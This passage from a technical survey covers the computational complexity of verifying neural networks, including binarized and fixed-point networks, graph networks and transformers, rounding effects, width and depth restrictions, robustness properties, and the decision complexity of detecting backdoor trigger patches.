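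1. Write the node's condition as a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≥ C. The threshold C absorbs the bias and batch normalisation, a rescaling step between the weighted sum and the activation. The left side is an integer, so one can round C up.
2. Replace each value x, which is −1 or 1, with 2b − 1, where b is 0 or 1.
3. Where the weight is −1, use "not b" instead of b. The condition now has the form "at least k of these n literals are true".

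One of their examples has weights 1 and −1 and a threshold of about −1.27. Rounding the threshold up gives x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1, which fails only for x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, so the node computes "b₁ or not b₂".

In the resulting relation, the output y is true exactly when at least k of n literals are true. The relation has n + 1 places, so networks whose nodes may have any number of inputs need infinitely many such relations, which do not form a finite constraint language. Adding up the inputs one at a time in a single auxiliary variable doesn't help, because the running total can exceed any fixed domain. The same difficulty arises with more bits. Henzinger and colleagues calculate that a sum of n products of b-bit numbers may need 2b + log₂ n + 1 bits, which is 27 bits for 784 inputs in an 8-bit network.

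Narodytska and colleagues instead spread the running total over many true/false variables. Their sequential counter has a variable r(i, j) that is true if at least j of the first i literals are true. It satisfies

r(i, j) = r(i − 1, j) or (lᵢ and r(i − 1, j − 1)),

where lᵢ is the i-th literal. Take the condition "at least two of x₁, not x₂ and x₃" with all three variables true, so that the literals are 1, 0 and 1.

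| Literals read | At least one true | At least two true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last entry is the node's output. Each step involves only four variables, so a finite language is now enough, and Schaefer's theorem applies to it. The language is NP-complete because it can express AND, OR and NOT.

The counter makes the formula larger, adding about n·k auxiliary variables per node. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) say the number of variables and clauses grows in proportion to n, which binary adders can achieve. Even so, they report that a network of a few hundred nodes can easily produce millions of clauses. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) uses another encoding, which sorts the literals with a circuit based on merge sort and reads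 off the k-th value. This encoding was designed for counting the inputs that cause an error, so it must preserve the number of solutions.

A solver can also work with the counting constraints directly, as in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020). For example, if a node's output must be 1 and n − k of its literals are already false, the solver sets all the others to true. Yang and colleagues add proofs that a separate program can check, and obtain certified answers for 99 per cent of the benchmark questions that have no solution. While building the checker, they found and fixed a bug in their solver.

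### When the number of bits is part of the input

The dichotomy theorem does not cover problems in which the number format is part of the input, because the domain then varies between instances. Alsmann and colleagues study this case for ReLU networks with linear and bit-vector specifications. Linear specifications are the usual lists of inequalities. Bit-vector specifications represent each number as a string of bits. They consist of equality tests between strings, which can first be modified by applying AND, OR and NOT at each bit position. These tests can be combined with "and" and "not".

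How an instance states the width matters as much as the specification. If the network's weights are written in the chosen format, the instance has at least as many bits as one number in that format. If the weights are ordinary fractions and the format is given separately, the width is written in binary. A width of 1,000,000 then takes only 20 bits to write, but a single value of that width takes a million. Alsmann and colleagues have in mind a network supplied with a recommended precision.

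| Network and arithmetic | Linear specifications | Bit-vector specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rational arithmetic | NP-complete | not considered |
| Weights already in the finite format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Rational weights, fixed-point format in the input | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational weights, floating-point format with constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
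| Rational weights, general floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |

In the second row, the certificate is the network's input. It is short because the instance contains numbers of the same width, and a verifier can evaluate the network and check either kind of specification in polynomial time. For linear specifications when the width is given in binary, the proof uses the fact that solvable linear programs have short solutions. That fact is about exact arithmetic, so the proof does not fully account for rounding when the width is exponential.

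The earlier PSPACE-hardness proof by Henzinger and colleagues starts from logical formulas with alternating quantifiers. For a formula with k "for all" variables, the network uses numbers with 2ᵏ bits, one for each assignment of those variables. A "for all" variable becomes a fixed bit string, and a "there exists" variable becomes a truth table listing its value in each case. For the formula "for all u there exists e with e ≠ u", the numbers have 2 bits, u is 01, and e = 10 is a solution. The network arranges the strings so that each variable depends only on earlier choices, and the specification tests the formula in all 2ᵏ cases at once.

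Henzinger and colleagues attribute the extra hardness to the networks, since satisfiability of these bit-vector formulas alone is only NP-complete. Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the specifications, since the problem stays in NP when they are linear. Each comparison varies only one of the two, but the hardness requires both, along with a bit width written in binary.

A direct construction combines bitwise operations with linear inequalities to check a program that uses a polynomial amount of memory. It represents each bit of memory by one long number whose t-th digit is the bit's value at time t. A node with weight 1/2 shifts the digits by one place, which lines up each moment with the next, so a bitwise formula can check every step of an exponentially long run simultaneously. The construction needs both because bitwise operations alone cannot compare different positions and linear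 inequalities cannot isolate individual digits.

For the upper bound, Alsmann and colleagues describe an automaton that reads the inputs and outputs digit by digit, starting with the least significant. Its state records which ReLU nodes are active and the carry from each sum. There are exponentially many states, but each has a short description, so polynomial memory is enough to search for an accepting path. General floating-point numbers are harder to handle because adding two of them requires first shifting one by the difference of their exponents. If the exponent width is variable, this shift can be exponentially long, and the automaton would have to store all the digits in between. The problem is still in NEXP, because one can guess an exponentially long input.

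The fixed-point proof works for weights that are short binary fractions, such as 3/4, but it has a gap for weights like 1/3. With an even number f of fractional binary digits, 1/3 rounds to (1 − 2⁻ᶠ)/3. Multiplying 3m by this weight, for a whole number m, gives m − m·2⁻ᶠ, and subtracting that from m leaves m·2⁻ᶠ. A few nodes can therefore shift m by f places, and f may be exponentially large.

Long shifts make the problem harder. With shifts by 1 and by f, a specification can treat a number as a grid with rows of f digits and compare each cell with its neighbours in both directions. Deciding whether an exponentially large grid can be filled according to such local rules is a standard NEXP-complete problem. Fixed-point verification with bit-vector specifications is therefore NEXP-complete if the weights can be arbitrary fractions, and PSPACE-complete only under a restriction such as limiting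 the weights to short binary fractions. The networks of Henzinger and colleagues can shift by long distances directly, because each instance encodes its shift distances in binary, so the NEXP upper bound they give for their own problem is tight.

None of this affects a format of 8 or 64 bits, for which the width is a constant and the problem stays in NP.

### Graph networks and transformers

Complexity beyond NP can also come from sources other than long numbers. A graph neural network takes as input a graph of any size with a list of numbers at each vertex. Each layer adds up the numbers of each vertex's neighbours and passes the sums, along with the vertex's own numbers, through a small feedforward network. A verification question might be whether a network that detects bots flags every account sending over 100 messages a minute, whatever the accounts around it do.

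Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025), in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, prove that verifying these networks is PSPACE-complete even though the width counts in full towards the instance size. The problem is already PSPACE-hard with 3-bit numbers and at most two outgoing edges per vertex. It is difficult because a counterexample can be a tree with exponentially many vertices. Their algorithm searches the tree one branch at a time, so it needs only polynomial memory. If the number of layers is bounded by a constant and the maximum number of neighbours is given in unary, the tree has polynomial size and verification is in coNP.

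This method fails if each layer also uses a global readout, a sum over all vertices of the graph, because the branches then depend on each other. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer et al., 2025) shows that finding a counterexample becomes NEXP-complete, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm. Limiting the number of vertices in the counterexample makes the search NP-complete.

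A transformer, the type of network behind language models, takes a text of any length as input. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) considers whether some text makes a transformer encoder accept. This problem is undecidable for a sufficiently expressive class of encoders. It is in NEXP for encoders with fixed-width arithmetic and periodic position information, and it is NEXP-hard for fixed-width encoders. Rounding therefore makes the problem decidable here, whereas it made an easy problem hard for identity networks.

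### Rounding can change the answer

A network and its rounded version compute different functions, so verifying one does not verify the other. Take a format whose numbers are multiples of 1/4 and that rounds results down. The network is

h = ReLU(x/2)

y = 4x − 8h

z = 2h

with the input specification 0 ≤ x ≤ 1/4. In exact arithmetic, y is always 0 and z equals x. The rounded network has only two possible inputs:

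| Input x | Exact h, y, z | Rounded h, y, z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1/4 | 1/8, 0, 1/4 | 0, 1, 0 |

Rounding 1/8 down to 0 changes whether the network is safe. If y ≥ 1/2 counts as an error, the exact network is safe and the rounded one is not, while the reverse is true if z ≥ 1/4 counts as an error.

Such discrepancies also occur in networks used in practice. Henzinger and colleagues cite earlier work that found properties that held at some precisions but not at others, and an attack on the floating-point version of a network that a verifier had proved robust in exact arithmetic. Verifying the rounded network directly avoids the mismatch, but the graph of each ReLU node is then a staircase whose number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits. Guessing a piece for each node therefore helps much less than it does for an exact ReLU, which has only two pieces.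 Wurm finds a related effect for backdoors, where limiting a trigger to a finite alphabet changes the problem instead of approximating it.

A proof in exact arithmetic can still hold for the rounded network if it leaves enough margin. In the example, rounding lowers h by less than 1/4, which raises y by less than 2 because the weight is −8. If exact verification showed that y stays at least 2 below the error region, the rounded network would also be safe.

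## Restrictions on a network's size and shape

The classification by activation function covers all networks, whatever their depth, width or number of inputs. In CSP terms, it fixes the constraint language but not how the constraints in an instance are connected. Restricting these connections may make a hard language easy. For networks, this means limiting the number of layers, the number of nodes per layer (the width), the number of inputs or the choice of weights. The networks below all use ReLU, for which unrestricted reachability is NP-complete.

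### One hidden layer, one output and three weights

The equivalence theorem turns every instance into one with a single hidden layer, but the new network has many outputs. Sälzer and Lange show that one output is enough, even if each inequality in the specifications contains only one variable. For a 3SAT formula with n variables and m clauses, their network computes

y = |x₁ − 1/2| + … + |xₙ − 1/2| − (p₁ + … + pₘ),

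with inputs between 0 and 1 and the output specification y = n/2. Two ReLU nodes compute each absolute value. One more node per clause computes the penalty pⱼ = ReLU(1 − the sum of the clause's literals). The absolute values add up to n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and the penalties can only lower y, so y = n/2 holds exactly at the satisfying assignments. For the three-clause formula encoded earlier, y is 3/2 at the satisfying assignment (0, 1, 0). It is 1/2 at (1, 1, 1), which violates the last clause, and 0 at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2).

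The hardness does not depend on the exact equation. Suppose the formula is unsatisfiable and each clause has three different variables. Then rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 violates some clause. Moving the inputs away from these rounded values lowers the absolute values by at least as much as it lowers that clause's penalty, so y never exceeds n/2 − 1.

Limiting each node to two incoming connections does not help either, because the nested expression

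ReLU(1 − ReLU(ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂) − q₃))

tests a clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃ two numbers at a time.

One might suspect that hardness needs weights that happen to fit together. Sälzer and Lange show that it doesn't: for any positive rational numbers c and d, reachability is NP-hard even if every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d. Their idea is to replace the truth values 0 and 1 with two numbers that the available weights can single out. For each variable x, compute

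p = ReLU(dx), q = ReLU(−cx), u = d − cp − cq,

and require u = 0. At most one of p and q is positive, so u = 0 forces one of them to be d/c. This happens only at x = 1/c, which stands for true, and x = −d/c², which stands for false. With c = 2 and d = 3, the two values are 1/2 and −3/4.

The published clause gadget has a sign error. True literals enter it as negative numbers and are multiplied by a negative weight, so they increase a term that they should cancel. The gadget is not needed, because p is d/c for a true variable and 0 for a false one, while q is the reverse. An output node for each clause can add d·p for every plain variable and d·q for every negated one. The specification then requires a total of at least d²/c, which is the contribution of one true literal (4.5 in the example). This version needs one hidden layer, while the published one has eight layers. If c = d and the specifications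 may contain several variables per inequality, Sälzer and Lange also remove the weight 0 by giving two copies of a node the weights c and −c, which cancel.

### A fixed number of inputs

The constructions above use at least one input per logical variable. Suppose instead that the number of inputs d is fixed, and that the network has one hidden layer of n ReLU nodes. Each node switches between its two pieces along a hyperplane in the input space (a line if d = 2, a plane if d = 3). The n hyperplanes cut the space into regions, and inside a region every node stays on one piece, so one linear program settles the region. The number of regions is at most

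C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of n objects. To see this, add the hyperplanes one at a time. The earlier ones cut the new hyperplane into pieces, each piece splits one old region in two, and the number of pieces follows the same formula in one dimension less.

| Inputs d | Regions for n = 100 nodes, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 3 | 166,751 |
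| 10 | about 1.9 · 10¹³ |
| 100 | 2¹⁰⁰, about 1.3 · 10³⁰ |

James Ferlez and Yasser Shoukry used this approach in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) to prove that verification takes polynomial time in the number of nodes when d is fixed. An algorithm can list the regions efficiently by adding the nodes one by one and using linear programs to find which existing regions each new hyperplane cuts.

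The argument extends to any fixed number of layers. Within a region of the first layer, the weighted sums of the second layer are again linear functions of the inputs (plus constants), so they cut the region along at most n further hyperplanes. With L layers of n nodes, the number of regions is at most the L-th power of the count above. For two inputs and three layers of 100 nodes, this bound is about 1.3 · 10¹¹. The bound is large, but it is polynomial in n when d and L are both fixed, so reachability is then in P. This is half of the answer to whether depth matters when the number of inputs is small, which the equivalence theorem left open.

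A running time of about nᵈ soon becomes impractical as d grows. A running time of f(d) · poly(n) is preferable because d affects only a factor in front and not the exponent. In parameterised complexity theory, problems that can be solved in such a time are called fixed-parameter tractable. A W[1]-hard problem has no such algorithm unless a standard conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1], is false. In their 2025 work on zonotope containment, Froese, Grillo and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network with one hidden layer has a positive output anywhere is W[1]-hard with respect to d.

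For reachability with biases, a short reduction gives the same conclusion. It starts from the clique problem, a standard W[1]-complete problem: does a graph with r vertices contain k vertices that are all joined to each other? The network has k inputs, and xᵢ names the i-th chosen vertex. Vertex v has the code 2^((i−1)r + v) as the i-th choice. Three ReLU nodes compute a tent, a function that is 1 at a given integer s and falls to 0 within a distance of 1/2:

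2ReLU(t − s + 1/2) − 4ReLU(t − s) + 2ReLU(t − s − 1/2).

The output y adds up two kinds of tents:

- for every i and every vertex v, a tent in xᵢ with its peak at the code of v as the i-th choice;
- for every i < j and all adjacent vertices v and w, a tent in xᵢ + xⱼ with its peak at the sum of their codes.

Tents with different integer peaks do not overlap, so each xᵢ and each xᵢ + xⱼ contributes at most 1. The output reaches k + k(k − 1)/2 only if every xᵢ is a code and every xᵢ + xⱼ is the sum of the codes of two adjacent vertices. A sum of two different powers of 2 determines both powers, so the chosen vertices are all adjacent to each other. Searching for a triangle in a graph with 100 vertices and 1,000 edges takes three inputs, 18,900 hidden nodes and the specification y ≥ 6.

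Froese et al. also concluded that the exponent must grow in proportion to d, which would make listing the regions essentially optimal. That conclusion assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was refuted in October 2026, so it is no longer supported. The W[1]-hardness result does not depend on the hypothesis. The hypothesis would have implied FPT ≠ W[1], but that conjecture could still be true without it.

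### One input and many layers

If depth is unlimited, the number of regions can be exponential even with one input. The function

T(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1/2)

rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the second half. Applying it twice gives two such peaks, and each further application doubles their number. Fifty copies in a row use 100 ReLU nodes and produce over 10¹⁵ linear pieces.

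Networks with one input occur as parts of neural additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature. Many people consider these models interpretable because one can plot each contribution. Explaining a prediction may involve checking whether fixing certain features guarantees it, which requires the smallest and largest values of the other features' contributions. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves that this problem is coNP-complete when the inputs are real numbers or come from a large range of discrete values. The main difficulty in the proof was to show hardness for a component with one input and one output, which the paper does by mapping ranges of the input to the points of an n-dimensional problem. If every feature takes its value from a fixed finite list, a program can try all the values, so the problem is in P.

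### Four nodes per layer

Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that reachability is NP-complete for ReLU networks with one input between 0 and 1, even if every hidden layer has only four nodes.

Their reduction from 3SAT stores a whole assignment in one number, using a base-4 digit for each logical variable. The digit 1 stands for true and 3 for false. Binary digits would not work, because the first bit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, while a ReLU network computes a continuous function. With digits 1 and 3, a valid code lies between 1/4 and 1/2 or between 3/4 and 1, and the function

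lead(x) = 1 + 8ReLU(x − 1/2) − 8ReLU(x − 3/4)

can change from 1 to 3 in the gap. The expression 4x − lead(x) then removes the first digit. To read all the digits without losing them, the network moves each one to the end of the code. For example, 7/16 is 0.13 in base 4, which stands for (true, false). One rotation turns it into 0.31, or 13/16, and the next restores 7/16.

A second number p records which clauses are violated. For each clause, the network replaces p with 3/4 + p/4, which puts a 3 in front of p's base-4 digits. If the clause has a true literal, the network then subtracts the 3/4 once. At the end, p has one digit 3 for each violated clause, so it is 0 if there are none. For the clauses "a or not b" and "not a or b", the input 7/16 gives p = 3/4, while 5/16, the code of (true, true), gives p = 0. Two nodes carry x and p, and a third does the intermediate calculations.

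So far this works only for valid codes, which are isolated points, but an input specification always describes a convex set, here the whole interval from 0 to 1. The network cannot turn every input in this interval into a valid code, because it computes a continuous function. If it produced two different codes, it would also produce the invalid values between them. It can still measure whether an input is invalid, and it needs a fourth node to carry this measurement to the output.

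For the measurement, Bournez and colleagues use a function F that removes the first digit if it is 1 or 3 and otherwise gives 1:

F(x) = 4x − 1 for 1/4 ≤ x < 1/2

F(x) = 4x − 3 for 3/4 ≤ x ≤ 1

F(x) = 1 otherwise.

Since F(1) = 1, an input with a wrong digit stays at 1. After n applications of this small function, the result is 0 exactly at the 2ⁿ valid codes. But F jumps at 1/4 and 3/4, so the network has to replace each jump with a steep ramp of width ε, which creates false zeros. With two digits, for example, the input 1/4 − ε/4 goes to 1/4 and then to 0. All the false zeros lie within ε of a valid code or of a shorter code such as 1/4, whose missing digits the network fills in with 1s. A small enough ε can be written with polynomially many bits, and it makes the later layers give almost the same result for a false zero as for the completed code. The final output is then 0 for some input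 if the formula is satisfiable, and at least 1/2 for every input if it is not.

| Width | Input restricted to valid codes | Any input between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | P |
| 2 | open | open |
| 3 | NP-complete | open |
| 4 | NP-complete | NP-complete |

In a network of width 1, every layer is a non-decreasing or non-increasing function of one number, so the whole network is too. A network with L layers has at most 2L + 2 linear pieces, and one can list them all. Bournez and colleagues conjecture that verification is already NP-hard at width 2. The difficulty at width 3 is that no node is left to carry the measurement past the clauses.

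### Few undetermined nodes and small treewidth

Many instances are easier than their number of ReLU nodes suggests, because only undetermined nodes, whose weighted sum can have either sign on the allowed inputs, need to be split into two cases. With k undetermined nodes, reachability can be decided by solving at most 2ᵏ linear programs, so it is fixed-parameter tractable in k.

In the small network of the first section, both nodes are undetermined over the whole square. In the smaller box 0.8 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0.1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.3, x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.5 and 0.9, so only x₁ + x₂ − 1 can change sign, and two linear programs are enough. A network with 10,000 nodes, of which 20 are undetermined, needs at most 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 linear programs. Simple interval arithmetic finds many determined nodes but can miss some, and each one it misses doubles the bound.

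Another standard restriction in CSP theory limits the constraint graph, which joins two variables whenever they occur in the same constraint. The graph has treewidth at most w if groups of at most w + 1 variables can be arranged in a tree so that every constraint fits inside a group and the groups containing any given variable form a connected part of the tree. Over a finite domain D, a program can work through the tree and record which of the at most |D|^(w+1) combinations of values in each group extend to a partial solution. For fixed D and w, this takes polynomial time however hard the constraint language is.

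This method fails over the real numbers, and the width-4 networks show that no other polynomial-time method can replace it unless P = NP. If each weighted sum is treated as one constraint, the four outputs of each layer can be grouped with the four weighted sums of the next. These groups, together with some smaller ones for the ReLU constraints, form a path, so the treewidth is at most 7 regardless of depth. Reachability is still NP-complete for these networks because a single real variable can encode a whole assignment.

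If a network's width and the number of bits per node are both constant, verification time grows only linearly with depth, because each layer has a fixed number of possible states. A layer of four 8-bit nodes, for example, has 2³², or about 4.3 billion. The linear bound does not apply to the hard instances of Bournez and colleagues, because their codes need two bits per logical variable, so the number of bits grows with the number of variables.

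### Applying the same network repeatedly

A network that controls a vehicle repeatedly receives the vehicle's state and changes it. Recurrent networks also apply one block repeatedly. For a network N with as many outputs as inputs, the reachability question is then whether some allowed input x leads to an output that meets the specification after at most T applications of N.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* shows that with four inputs and width 4, this question can express any computation. The proof simulates a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. Such a machine has finitely many internal states and a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The four numbers are:

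- x₁, the tape to the left of the head, read outwards from the head, in base 4 with digits 1 and 3;
- x₂, a few digits for the internal state, followed by the tape from the head onwards;
- x₃, working space;
- x₄, a flag for invalid inputs.

Moving the head shifts digits from one number to the other. For example, if we ignore the state digits, the left part might be 0.31 in base 4, or 13/16, and the right part 0.133, or 31/64. The machine reads the 1, writes a 3 and moves right. The left part becomes (3 + 13/16)/4 = 61/64, or 0.331 in base 4, and the right part becomes 4 · 31/64 − 1 = 15/16, or 0.33. Each such change is linear for a given state and symbol. Because there are gaps between valid codes, ReLU nodes can join the finitely many cases into one continuous function.

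The simulation must be exact because every shift multiplies an error by 4. An error of δ grows to about 4ᵏδ after k steps, so an approximate network would have to be larger to simulate more steps.

Here the flag x₄ handles the gaps by checking digits as the simulation runs. Before each simulated step, the network replaces x₄ with the maximum of x₄ and an error value, which is 0 if the next digits and the state are valid and positive otherwise. For x₁ = 1/3, which is 0.111… in base 4, the first part of this test gives 0. For x₁ = 1/8, or 0.02 in base 4, it gives 1/2, and x₄ can never fall below 1/2 afterward. The output specification requires an accepting state and x₄ = 0, so an invalid start cannot produce a false yes. Digits that the head never reaches remain unchecked, but changing them to 1 would not affect the run.

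The input specification fixes the machine's starting state and leaves the tape free. The reachability problem is then to decide whether the machine accepts some tape within the time limit, and its complexity depends on how the instance encodes that limit. Writing a limit of T steps takes T symbols in unary but only about log₂ T in binary, so a short binary instance can allow exponentially many steps. The results in the last column below follow from the same simulation when the input specification allows only one starting point. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

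| Limit on the number of steps | Start chosen from a region | Start fixed |
|---|---|---|
| T in unary | NP-complete | in P |
| T in binary | NEXP-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| No limit | undecidable | undecidable |

If T, the limit on how many times the network is applied, is written in unary, chaining T copies of the network gives an ordinary network of width 4 and polynomial size, so the problem stays in NP. If T is written in binary, the chained network would be exponentially deep, and a starting point may need exponentially many digits. Guessing the starting point and running the network on it takes exponential time, so the problem is in NEXP. Without a limit on the number of applications, reachability is undecidable, because an algorithm for it would decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

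Unlimited reachability is undecidable even for a single fixed network with a constant number of ReLU nodes. *Iterated Narrow Networks* constructs such a network by simulating a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape. The program is encoded in the starting point, so the same network can simulate every Turing machine. This is consistent with the bound of 2ᵏ linear programs, which applies to a single application of a network with k ReLU nodes. Each node can be on a different linear piece at each application, so there are up to 2^(kT) cases after T steps.

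Width 1 remains easy when T is in unary. A monotone continuous function maps an interval to an interval, so only the two endpoints need to be followed. For smooth activations, the width-6 hardness result with a tolerance also covers T in unary. The case of T in binary is open because the proof would need numbers with exponentially many digits.

The simulation relies on multiplying by 4 to bring hidden digits to the front. A network that never increases the distance between two points cannot do this, and training methods for some networks that are applied repeatedly enforce this property. *Iterated Narrow Networks* suggests that reachability for such networks is neither NEXP-hard nor undecidable, but this is unproven.

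## Properties for all inputs, nested quantifiers and uncertain weights

Reachability, like every CSP, is the problem of deciding whether suitable values exist. Safety requirements usually have the opposite form, since every allowed input must give an acceptable output. Some problems combine both forms, such as deciding whether a network contains a backdoor, meaning a patch of pixels that forces the same class on every image. In other problems the unknowns are the weights, because hardware faults can change them or training has to find them. For ReLU networks, the complexity of all these problems depends mainly on the order of the quantifiers and on whether the unknowns are inputs or weights.

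### Requirements on every input

The simplest requirement is an interval property, which holds when every input that meets the input specification gives an output that meets the output specification. It fails exactly when some allowed input gives an output that violates at least one of the output inequalities. For r output inequalities, a verifier can solve r reachability problems, each of which replaces the output specification with the reverse of a different inequality. The property holds if the answer to all r problems is no.

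Other requirements compare two networks, with linear conditions linking their inputs x and x′. Wurm studied the first four properties below in 2024 and the last three in a September 2026 paper.

| Property | Link between x and x′ | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence of N and N′ | x′ = x | N(x) differs from N′(x) |
| Standard robustness at p | x′ = p, and each coordinate of x is within ε of p | An output changes by more than δ |
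| Lipschitz robustness at p | The same | An output changes by more than L times the largest change in an input |
| Global standard robustness | Each coordinate of x is within ε of x′ | An output changes by more than δ |
| Non-interference | x and x′ agree on the public inputs | An output differs, so it depends on a secret input |
| Monotonicity | x′ is x with one chosen coordinate raised | An output is lower at x′ than at x |
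| Counterfactual fairness | x′ is x with a protected attribute changed | The two classes differ |

Once we choose the output that violates a property, or the pair of classes that differ, we can write the violation as a list of linear inequalities, so finding it is a reachability problem. For example, a rise d in an output violates Lipschitz robustness if d > L(xᵢ − pᵢ) and d > L(pᵢ − xᵢ) for every i. All these properties are therefore in coNP for piecewise linear activations. For networks of identity nodes, they are in P because each search is a linear program.

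A single construction proves coNP-hardness for ReLU. It starts from Wurm's clause-counting network M, whose maximum is m for a satisfiable 3SAT formula with m clauses and at most m − 1 for an unsatisfiable one. One more node computes

g = ReLU(M − (m − 1)).

For an unsatisfiable formula, g is 0 everywhere. For a satisfiable one, g is 1 at a satisfying assignment and 0 at the point (1/2, …, 1/2), where every literal has the value 0. Several hardness proofs follow at once:

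- The network g is equivalent to a network that always outputs 0 exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.
- If all inputs are secret, non-interference means that the network is constant, which holds for g in the same case.
- A classifier with the scores g and 1/2 picks the second class at (1/2, …, 1/2). It is robust there for ε = 1/2 exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.
- With an extra input t between 0 and 1, the output ReLU(g − t) falls as t rises only if g is positive somewhere.

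These problems are thus coNP-complete for ReLU networks, but they can be harder with curved activations. If nodes can square their inputs, a network can compute each polynomial in a system of equations of the form p(x) = 0 and add up the squares. This sum is positive for every input exactly when the system has no solution. Verifying the interval property "the output is positive" is therefore complete for ∀ℝ, the class of problems whose complements are in ∃ℝ.

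Requiring a classifier to be robust at every input with the same margin ε is usually pointless. If there are two classes and we move from an input of one class to an input of the other in steps shorter than ε, some step must change the class, which violates robustness. Wurm notes that the only exceptions are artificial networks whose two scores tie on a whole strip between the classes.

### Euclidean distance

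In these reductions, distance is the largest change in any coordinate, so the allowed inputs form a box. Euclidean balls are not semilinear, but classification robustness is still in coNP for them. This is because, once the linear pieces are known, finding the nearest point where a wrong class scores as high as the correct one is a convex quadratic program.

In the small network of the first section, suppose the wrong class has score y, the right class has score 3/4, and the image is (1/2, 1/2). If both nodes are active, y ≥ 3/4 requires x₁ ≥ 7/8, and the nearest point to the image is (7/8, 1/2), at distance 3/8. In the two cases with one active node, the nearest points are (7/8, 1/8) and (7/8, 7/8), both at distance about 0.53. The classifier is therefore robust for every Euclidean radius below 3/8.

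Privacy properties concern distant inputs instead. Wurm considers an observer who sees only a network's output and tries to reconstruct the input. The output determines the input up to a distance δ if any two allowed inputs with outputs in the observed range are at most δ apart. In the same small network, an observer who sees y = 1 can infer that x₁ = 1 but learns nothing about x₂, since every point on the edge from (1, 0) to (1, 1) gives this output.

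Distance is a convex function, so its maximum over a bounded polyhedron is reached at a corner, although finding the two most distant points of a polyhedron is NP-hard in general. Corners have coordinates short enough to guess, so a verifier can guess one together with the linear pieces and check that the distance exceeds δ. The problem is therefore coNP-complete for the Euclidean distance too. Wurm's proof also covers distances that use p-th powers instead of squares, for each fixed positive integer p. For fractional p, the final check compares sums of irrational roots, and no polynomial-time method for that is known.

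Neither argument covers standard robustness when the network has several outputs and distances between inputs and between outputs are both Euclidean. A violation requires a small change in the inputs to produce a large change in the outputs, so searching for one means maximizing a convex function over a region with a curved boundary.

### Sontag's theorem

The problems so far have one kind of quantifier. For mixed quantifiers, Wurm uses the short formula that describes a piecewise linear network. A ReLU node with weighted sum s and output h satisfies

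(s ≥ 0 and h = s) or (s ≤ 0 and h = 0).

The formula joins such conditions for all nodes with "and". Because the weights are constants, the formula belongs to the language of real addition, which does not allow variables to be multiplied together.

A property of the network then becomes a statement with quantifiers in front of this formula. The node values do not add quantifier alternations. In a "there exists" block, they are additional variables under the same quantifier, and a "for all" block takes the form "for all inputs and all node values, if the node values are correct, then …".

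Sontag proved in *Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy* (1985) that deciding such statements with k alternating blocks of quantifiers is complete for the k-th level of the polynomial hierarchy. At the second level, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ when the statements have the form "there exists … for all …" and for Π₂ᵖ when they have the form "for all … there exists …".

The statements quantify over all real numbers, but the hierarchy quantifies only over short bit strings, so the proof has to show that short rational numbers suffice. Take the statement "there exists x such that F(x, y) holds for all y". Eliminating y from the inequalities in F gives the hyperplanes that bound the set of suitable x. There may be exponentially many hyperplanes, but their coefficients are short because they are determinants formed from coefficients of F. If the set is not empty, it contains a point determined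 by a small number of these hyperplanes, and Cramer's rule shows that the point's coordinates are also short. Each further block of quantifiers lengthens the numbers polynomially, so the number of blocks must be fixed.

Sontag's theorem gives upper bounds for properties that mix quantifiers. One example is the property that a classifier is vulnerable everywhere, meaning that for every allowed input there is a small change that alters its class. Checking this property is in Π₂ᵖ, but nobody has proved it Π₂ᵖ-hard. The theorem's lower bound is for statements of real addition in general, and the statements that describe a particular network property may be easier to decide, so each property needs its own hardness proof.

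An early result for networks at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy comes from research on explanations. A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that determining whether a sufficient reason of a given size exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for feedforward networks called multilayer perceptrons.

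### Backdoors

Someone who controls a network's training data can plant a backdoor, so that the network classifies ordinary images normally but assigns a chosen class to any image that contains a particular small patch, called the trigger. In Wurm's formal version, an instance consists of a network, the positions of the patch, a finite list of permitted pixel values, an input specification and a target class. The problem is to decide whether some choice of patch values makes the network output the target class for every allowed setting of the other inputs.

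This problem is in Σ₂ᵖ because one can guess the patch and then check that it works, which means verifying an interval property, a problem in coNP. To prove hardness, Wurm reduces from the problem of deciding, for a 3SAT formula whose variables fall into two groups, u and v, whether some assignment to u leaves a formula that no assignment to v satisfies. That problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

1. Build the clause-counting network M, with one input per variable.
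2. Let the inputs for u form the patch, and let 0 and 1 be the permitted values.
3. Use M as the score of the first class and the constant m − 1/2 as the score of the second class, which is the target.

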